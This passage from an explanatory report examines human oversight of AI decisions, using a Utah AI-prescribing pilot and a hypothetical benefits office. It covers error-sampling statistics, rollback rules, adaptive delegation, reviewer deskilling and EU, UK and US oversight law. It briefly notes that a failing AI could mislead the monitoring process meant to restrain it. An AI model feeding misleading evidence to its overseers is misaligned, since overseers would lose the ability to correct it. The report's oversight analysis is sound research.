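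If Nolla has a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical failure, every prescription goes back to physicians, and the company must report the incident within 24 hours. The state's signed *Agreement* with Nolla's parent company also requires every party to sign any change to the safety protocol, so the company can't loosen it on its own. A physician chosen by the licensing board oversees the reviews. These are good rules, but the rollback depends on somebody noticing and reporting harm, and on Nolla having enough physicians to take over all the work.

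### What a run without errors can prove

Suppose physicians find no harmful error in Nolla's first 100 cases. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean run, at 95% confidence, solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{which gives roughly } p = \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Cases without a harmful error | True rate could be as high as |
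|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |

A clean first stage therefore can't rule out harm to 1 patient in 34. That risk may be acceptable for acne cream, since the usual side effects are redness and peeling, but it would not be for a heart drug.

The table also assumes that physicians notice every harmful error. If they catch 80%, finding none in 100 cases is compatible with a harmful error rate of about 3.7%. Agreement rates are even weaker evidence. An AI that physicians agree with 93% of the time in the long run has about a 29% chance of reaching at least 95% agreement on 100 cases. A physician who signs without reading agrees with the AI every time, so poor review makes the AI look ready for less review. An organization that uses agreement as its test should make at least some of the reviews blind.

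Later samples have to detect a problem that the early stages missed or that began afterwards. With an error rate of 3%, a weekly sample of 50 contains at least one error with probability

$$1 - 0.97^{50} = 78\%.$$

At 0.6% the probability is only 26%. Nolla's final stage samples a share of cases, so its ability to detect errors depends on volume. In a month with 300 prescriptions, a 10% sample is 30 cases, and at a 3% error rate the sample would contain no errors two times in five.

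A rollback rule also has to allow for chance. If the benefits office restored full review after any error in its weekly 50, an AI with an acceptable error rate of 0.6% would return to full review about once a month. If the office waited for two errors in the same week, that AI would trigger the rule in under 4% of weeks. An AI with a 3% error rate would trigger it in 44% of weeks and have a 90% chance of doing so within four weeks. The second rule seems better for ordinary mistakes, but one severe error should still restore full review while somebody finds the cause.

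### Model updates and new populations

All these calculations assume that past and future cases come from the same pool. A vendor that replaces the model breaks that assumption, even if the new version is better on average, because its errors may fall on different cases. In a commentary that TechTarget describes, Michelle Mello of Stanford warns that vendors may change a tool substantially after adoption without facing the original scrutiny again.

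Evidence from one group of users also gives weaker support for extending the AI to another. Nolla's pilot excludes anyone under 18, but the company's chief medical advisor hopes to extend it to patients as young as 13, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The company tested more than 10,000 cases before launch, and NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports over 96% agreement with doctors in its internal tests. Neither those tests nor a year without errors among adults would show how well the AI questions a 13-year-old, who may not know her medical history.

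After a small update to the AI, an organization could rerun old cases whose right answers it knows, then repeat a short version of the first stage. For a new age group or a new kind of claim, it should probably start from the beginning.

### Updating authority as results arrive

Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes to adjust authority continuously. The organization acts on a blend of the AI's recommendation and one from an independently validated process:

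$$u = \alpha\, u_{AI} + (1-\alpha)\, u_{ref}.$$

The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the AI's authority. To set it, the organization keeps a running belief about which of several hidden conditions it is in. Each period, it first allows for the chance that conditions have changed, which gives a forecast $\Pi(i)$ for each condition $i$. It then updates the forecast with new evidence $q(i)$ by Bayes' rule:

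$$b(i) = \frac{q(i)\,\Pi(i)}{\sum_j q(j)\,\Pi(j)}.$$

Suppose the benefits office is 90% sure that its supply of pay records is normal. A normal supply goes wrong in 5% of weeks, and a faulty one recovers in 10%. The forecast for "normal" is $0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.865$. If this week's evidence favours a fault by 0.7 to 0.3, the belief falls to

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.865}{0.3 \times 0.865 + 0.7 \times 0.135} = 73\%.$$

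Dixon's policy then picks the weight with the highest expected value after subtracting several penalties. One penalty, "Belief-at-Risk", combines how uncertain the belief is, how fast it is changing and how bad the consequences could be. This penalty grows with $\alpha$ and is zero when the AI has no authority. Other penalties cover operational risk, the cost of review and departures from the validated process.

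A simplified version for a single period makes the trade-off visible. Let $G$ be the expected gain from following the AI completely, $R$ the Belief-at-Risk penalty for doing so, and $D$ the penalty for departing completely from the validated process. Leaving out the other penalties, the organization maximizes $\alpha G - \alpha R - \alpha^2 D$, so

$$\alpha = \frac{G - R}{2D},$$

kept between 0 and 1. With $G = 10$, $R = 4$ and $D = 5$, the AI gets a weight of 0.6. If $R$ doubles, the weight falls to 0.2, and once $R$ reaches 10 the AI has no say. The full policy also looks ahead, since today's authority affects what the organization will learn.

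In simulations, Dixon's policy scored best when the AI was fragile, improving or good, while a simpler rule that pulls decisions towards the validated process did better when the AI was persistently poor. Dixon's policy had an advantage because the score was the same objective it is built to maximize. Dixon also replayed historical market data, but a replay can't show how people in a real organization would respond.

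The proposal rests on assumptions that a benefits office would struggle to meet:

- The organization can list the hidden conditions, and knows how often they change and what each would cost.
- It has a validated alternative to fall back on.
- The evidence about conditions is sound. In Dixon's design that evidence comes from the AI itself, so a failing AI could mislead the process that is meant to restrain it. A separate record of past reliability offers some protection.
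- Decisions can be blended. An investor can buy half as many shares, but an office can't half-refuse a claim.

The office can use a simpler version of this method. For each type of claim, it could estimate the probability that the AI's error rate is below 3.4%, the earlier threshold at which careful review becomes worthwhile, and let the AI act alone only if that probability is at least 95%. If the office starts by treating every error rate as equally likely, 2 errors in 200 checked claims give a probability of 97%, so the AI can act alone. With 3 errors, the probability is 91%, which is too low.

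If the supplier then replaced the model, the office might count each old claim as a quarter of a claim. The same 2 errors in 200 would then give a probability of only about 68%, and the office would resume review until new results came in. The weight of a quarter is a judgment, and the office should choose it before knowing which decision it would support. The calculation also assumes that the checkers find every error and that errors occur independently, but a fault in the pay records would cause errors in many claims at once.

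### What happens to reviewers' skills

Rolling back the AI's authority works only if people can still do the job. The most direct evidence that they might not comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting polyps. They compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the system was introduced. In the three months before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

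The study was observational, so something other than the AI may explain the result. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to the AI directing their attention, which would harm patients just as much but might be easier to reverse.

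Pilots lose some skills faster than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots' instrument scanning and aircraft control had mostly held up, but many struggled to track their position and recognize instrument failures without automation. This suggests that a benefits reviewer who relies on AI is at greater risk of no longer noticing that a pay record looks old than of forgetting the income rule.

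The obvious remedy is scheduled unaided work. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. If the benefits office already runs ten blind second reviews a day, it can use them for similar practice without adding work, because they are unaided. Rotating them among 20 reviewers gives each person two or three a week.

That may not be enough. The Polish endoscopists still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI, yet they found fewer adenomas in those procedures than they had before AI was introduced. The office should therefore track how well reviewers do on unaided claims and assign more of them if results slip. New reviewers have no earlier skill to maintain, so they need more practice, perhaps several months of deciding claims themselves.

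### The case for removing routine review

If an AI is demonstrably better than its reviewers, routine review can make decisions worse. With the 80% catch rate and 2% wrong-override rate assumed earlier, a careful reviewer at the benefits office improves accuracy only if the AI's error rate is above

$$\frac{0.02}{0.8 + 0.02} = 2.4\%.$$

Suppose a new model is wrong about 1% of claims. In 1,000 claims, careful reviewers would correct 8 of its 10 errors and add about 20 of their own, leaving 22 wrong decisions instead of 10. They would also need 36 minutes per claim. In medicine, requiring review can leave a patient without tablets while she waits for a doctor.

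Medical and consumer groups resist this conclusion. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged Utah's licensing board to press for continued physician oversight of renewals. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objects that designs like Utah's make human review episodic instead of continuous. They do, but episodic review is worse only if continuous review prevents more harm than it causes, and with a good enough AI it may not.

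A better reply is that the evidence that the AI is "demonstrably" better came from people checking it, and that evidence becomes outdated once they stop. This is a strong argument for permanent random samples and for the power to restore review, though it doesn't require a person to read every case. Another reply is that the office could lower the wrong-override rate. If reviewers could depart from the AI only by citing a document it hadn't seen, they might wrongly override 0.2% of correct recommendations instead of 2%. Even if their catch rate fell to 50%, they would correct 5 of the 10 errors and add 2. Review would improve accuracy again, but it would take 600 hours to reduce wrong decisions by 3.

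That price is too high for most approvals. It may also be too high for refusals, because a 1% error rate puts them, too, below the 1.5% threshold at which the office's earlier figures justified reviewing them. If the office still wants a person to make every refusal, the reason would then be to give claimants a chance to contest the decision, and no longer to improve accuracy.

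## What laws and regulators require

In the EU, a decision with legal effects generally needs either a person who really takes part in it or a specific exception, however accurate the AI is. If the benefits office's AI were wrong about only 1% of claims, ending human review, even of refusals, would be the better choice by the office's own figures, but the law may not allow it.

### Which rules are in force

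The EU has two main laws on the subject. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and its Article 22 covers decisions made solely by automated means. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for *high-risk* systems, which include tools for hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits. Under the Act, the company that develops such a system is the provider and the organization that uses it is the deployer.

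The EU AI Act's high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed, so late standards alone won't move them again. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* does not include Articles 14 and 26, which cover human oversight, in its list of changes, so their wording stands.

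The duties apply to systems already in use before those dates only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. An EU benefits office could therefore run its current system for more than three years without meeting these duties, and a private insurer that never significantly changes its system might never have to meet them.

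The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR in February 2026. In the US, a White House budget office memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21, sets minimum practices for federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI, but does not cover companies. Some states regulate particular sectors. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, but legislators postponed its February 2026 start. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year before fines.

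Singapore relies on guidance. In November 2025 its financial regulator proposed guidelines on AI risk that would make the boards and senior managers of banks and insurers responsible for overseeing AI. In January 2026 the government published a voluntary framework for AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

| | EU | UK | US | South Korea | Singapore |
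|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | GDPR binding; AI Act duties from December 2027 | Binding | Binding on federal agencies; some state laws | Binding, fines delayed | Guidance |
| Authority | Power to override and stop | "Meaningful" involvement | Human oversight and intervention | Human supervision | Approval at set checkpoints |
| Competence | Competence, training, support | In guidance | Training and assessment | Not set out in the Act | Training advised |
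| Time per case | No minimum | No minimum | No minimum | No minimum | No minimum |
| Records | System logs, at least six months | No fixed period | Four years for hiring data in California | Documents on safety measures | Logging advised |
| Human review on request | Solely automated decisions | Solely automated decisions | Federal agencies, when appropriate | Fully automated decisions | Advised in finance |

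### Authority to change the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR bans decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. The 800 claims that the benefits office leaves unread each day would fall under the ban even if the AI approved all of them. In the EU, the office would probably need a law authorizing it to decide claims this way.

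In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) considered whether an organization can avoid the ban by having somebody else make the final decision. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the details as trade secrets and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

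The CJEU ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the woman who was refused a loan could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, which produced the score, and the bank could not have given her one because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates the score.

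The court came close to asking who has real authority. It didn't say how much reliance is too much, so it is less clear how an organization should apply the ruling. The case concerned a score that one company sent to another. The same reasoning could apply to an office whose reviewers nearly always follow its own AI, but the court didn't decide that.

The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would no longer treat the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions. National governments seemed to drop this change in an early draft, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). They agreed their position on the wider package on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations can start once the European Parliament agrees its own position (The Brussels Times,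 *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*). The existing Article 22 applies until negotiations finish.

The UK has loosened its ban on solely automated decisions but is more explicit that nominal human review does not count. Organizations can now fully automate most decisions with significant effects if they provide safeguards, though stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". The regulator, the ICO, adds in its guidance that reviewers need the authority and competence to go against a recommendation and should weigh it against other information.

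California's privacy rules for businesses will apply a more detailed test from January 2027. A human reviewer counts only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The Polish clerks would have met the last condition, at least formally, but many had no time for the analysis.

A rule that applies only when no human takes part encourages the rubber-stamping that Green worries about. The US memorandum avoids this by treating an agency's AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects, whether or not a person oversees it.

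The AI Act also regulates systems that have human overseers, and it divides responsibility for oversight between the provider and the deployer. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The provider must build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely.

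*Article 26* of the EU AI Act requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. A benefits office would therefore need someone with the power to suspend the system, and a way for reviewers to raise concerns with that person.

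Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. The deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for police, migration, border and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate. The exception covers policing, the setting of the wrongful arrest in Detroit. The article also doesn't require the second person to be unaware of the first one's conclusion. The Houston laboratory's blind checks suggest that this omission could matter.

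### Competence

The 2026 amendments softened a separate duty to train staff about AI. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support" their staff's knowledge of AI, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The stricter wording in Article 26 still applies to people who oversee high-risk systems.

Organizations may find the legal wording easy to satisfy on paper. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that teams point to an organizational chart and assume it is enough. A chart shows who holds the job, but the organization would need test results to show that that person can spot an incorrect refusal.

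The AI Act requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier object that much of the bias comes from the design of the system and the setting in which people use it. Deployers, rather than providers, mostly control that setting.

State laws on health insurance are more specific about who must decide. Since 2025, California has required that a denial based on medical necessity come from a physician or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues involved.

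### Time

None of these rules sets a minimum review time per case. A fixed minimum would be hard to justify, because a simple renewal and a disputed disability claim need very different amounts of time. But without one, an organization can appoint a competent reviewer with full authority and still assign her too many claims to review carefully, such as 50 a day.

Arizona's rule comes closer than most to requiring genuine human review. Since July 2026, a medical director there has had to review each medical-necessity denial individually, using independent judgment and not relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds would be unlikely to meet that standard.

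The best argument that the AI Act requires deployers to give reviewers enough time is that "necessary support" includes it. However, Article 26 leaves deployers free to organize their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. The provider's instructions might also set a time requirement, since deployers must follow them. If a provider specified at least 36 minutes for each reviewed claim, the benefits office could review no more than 200 a day with its present staff. Providers have little reason to write such an instruction, since it would make their product more expensive to use.

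### Records

The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months. Other laws may require longer. If none did, a benefits office that received a claim in March could delete the claim's log that autumn, and an auditor who reopened old refusals the following spring would have no log to examine. California's employment rules require employers to keep data from automated hiring tools for four years.

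The Act also doesn't require a system's automatic log to show what the reviewer did. The log could contain the AI's recommendation and the time of the final decision without showing whether anyone opened the payslip. An office that wants to calculate a catch rate therefore has to record more than the Act requires.

The Act requires deployers to make sure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, to the extent that they control it. An office that keeps supplying January pay records for decisions in March would arguably break this rule, even if its reviewers caught some of the resulting errors.

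South Korean law requires operators of high-impact AI to keep documents on their safety measures, including human supervision. But the lawyers' group Minbyun has criticized the law because the "users" it protects are mostly hospitals, banks and public bodies that use AI, not the patients or applicants their decisions affect.

### Human review on request

When an organization relies on the contract or consent exception in Article 22 of the GDPR, the person affected can demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. The CJEU added that a law authorizing automated decisions must provide at least the same rights. The UK's new rules have similar safeguards. US agencies must offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. South Korea's data protection law lets people refuse certain fully automated decisions, and Singapore's financial regulator has advised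 firms since 2018 to let customers ask for a review.

These rights help only people who use them, and the Medicare Advantage figures suggest that few will. The AI Act should help a little, because deployers will have to tell people when a high-risk system was used to help make a decision about them.

The European and British rights are also limited to solely automated decisions. If a reviewer signed a refusal without reading the file, the claimant has to argue that the review was nominal before she can claim a proper one under these rules. The office holds the evidence for that, such as records of how long the file was open. She may have a separate right of appeal under benefits law, which will probably be more useful for most claimants.

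### Laux's case for institutionalized distrust

Most of these rules rely on finding suitable people and giving them power. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) argues that an organization should expect its overseers to fail, since they may lack competence or have bad incentives, and design for that. The AI Act addresses competence, but Laux thinks it gives little guidance on how to make oversight effective.

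Laux first separates two roles. In one, there is no decision until a person acts, and in the other, a person corrects a decision that an AI has made or supported. He then takes six principles from democratic theory, which has long assumed that officials can't simply be trusted. In the benefits office, they might work like this:

| Principle | Change in the office | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Managers show why a person should review these claims, and how | Tests before launch |
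| Periodical mandates | Reviewers serve fixed terms | Training, lost experience |
| Collective decisions | Two people decide each refusal | Half as much time each |
| Limited competence of institutions | Whoever sets caseloads can't also test the review | Separate staff |
| Justiciability and accountability | Claimants can challenge reviewers' decisions before an outside body | Appeals, and more cautious reviewers |
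| Transparency | The office publishes its catch rate and wrong-override rate | Bad publicity |

Some of these costs are large. If the AI recommended 300 refusals a day and two people had to decide each one, every reviewer would have

$$\frac{7{,}200}{300 \times 2} = 12 \text{ minutes}$$

per refusal instead of 24, with no time left for approvals. A second person is worth that only if she catches errors that the first one would miss even with twice the time, and the MASAI trial gives some reason to doubt that she would.

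Fixed terms also take a lot of staff time. If the 20 reviewers served for two years each, the office would have to train 10 new ones a year. At three months each, training would take up 30 of the 240 months of work the office pays for each year, or 12.5%. Rotation might stop reviewers from growing complacent, but it would also remove people with long experience, and such experience may have helped Allegheny County's call workers.

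Separating the people who run the review from those who test it, as suggested earlier, looks like the best value because the office needs only a few testers. The justification principle overlaps with Green's proposal that agencies show their oversight works before they rely on it. Laux's argument is normative, and he didn't test whether offices that follow his principles catch more errors. But the principles address incentives and conflicts of interest, which a duty to appoint someone competent does not.

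### What enforcement has tested

Regulators can't yet enforce Articles 14 and 26 because the duties in them haven't taken effect. But under data protection law, at least one court has already examined closely whether a human fallback is real. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) overlooks that law when it argues that if anything settles this question before late 2027, it will be contracts.

Uber deactivated the accounts of several drivers whom it accused of fraud. It said that its staff had reviewed the cases, and in 2021 a court in Amsterdam accepted this. On appeal in 2023, the judges considered what Uber could prove about the review, not just whether a reviewer was present. They decided that the human involvement was little more than a symbolic act, so Article 22 applied. Uber's reviewers worked in an office in Krakow, and the drivers had no chance to give them their side.

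In 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company about 492,000 euros for not properly explaining why it had automatically rejected credit card applications from people with good credit. The company could have avoided the fine by explaining its decisions, without employing human reviewers. The complaint about the Home Office's IPIC tool concerns reviewers' working conditions more directly, but the ICO has not announced a decision.

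The existing rules therefore cover an organization's working conditions mostly through general words such as "meaningful", "effective" and "support". A court willing to interpret those words broadly can apply them to caseloads and targets, as the Amsterdam judges' approach suggests, but an organization that wants to do the minimum can interpret them as requiring only a job title and a training certificate. Singapore's voluntary framework for AI agents is more direct and advises organizations to check regularly whether their human oversight still works.

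Regulators will also have to decide what counts as proof of compliance. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may not show whether oversight works, and experiments with real overseers, which take far more resources. An office that handles 1,000 claims a day can afford a seeding test like the one described earlier.
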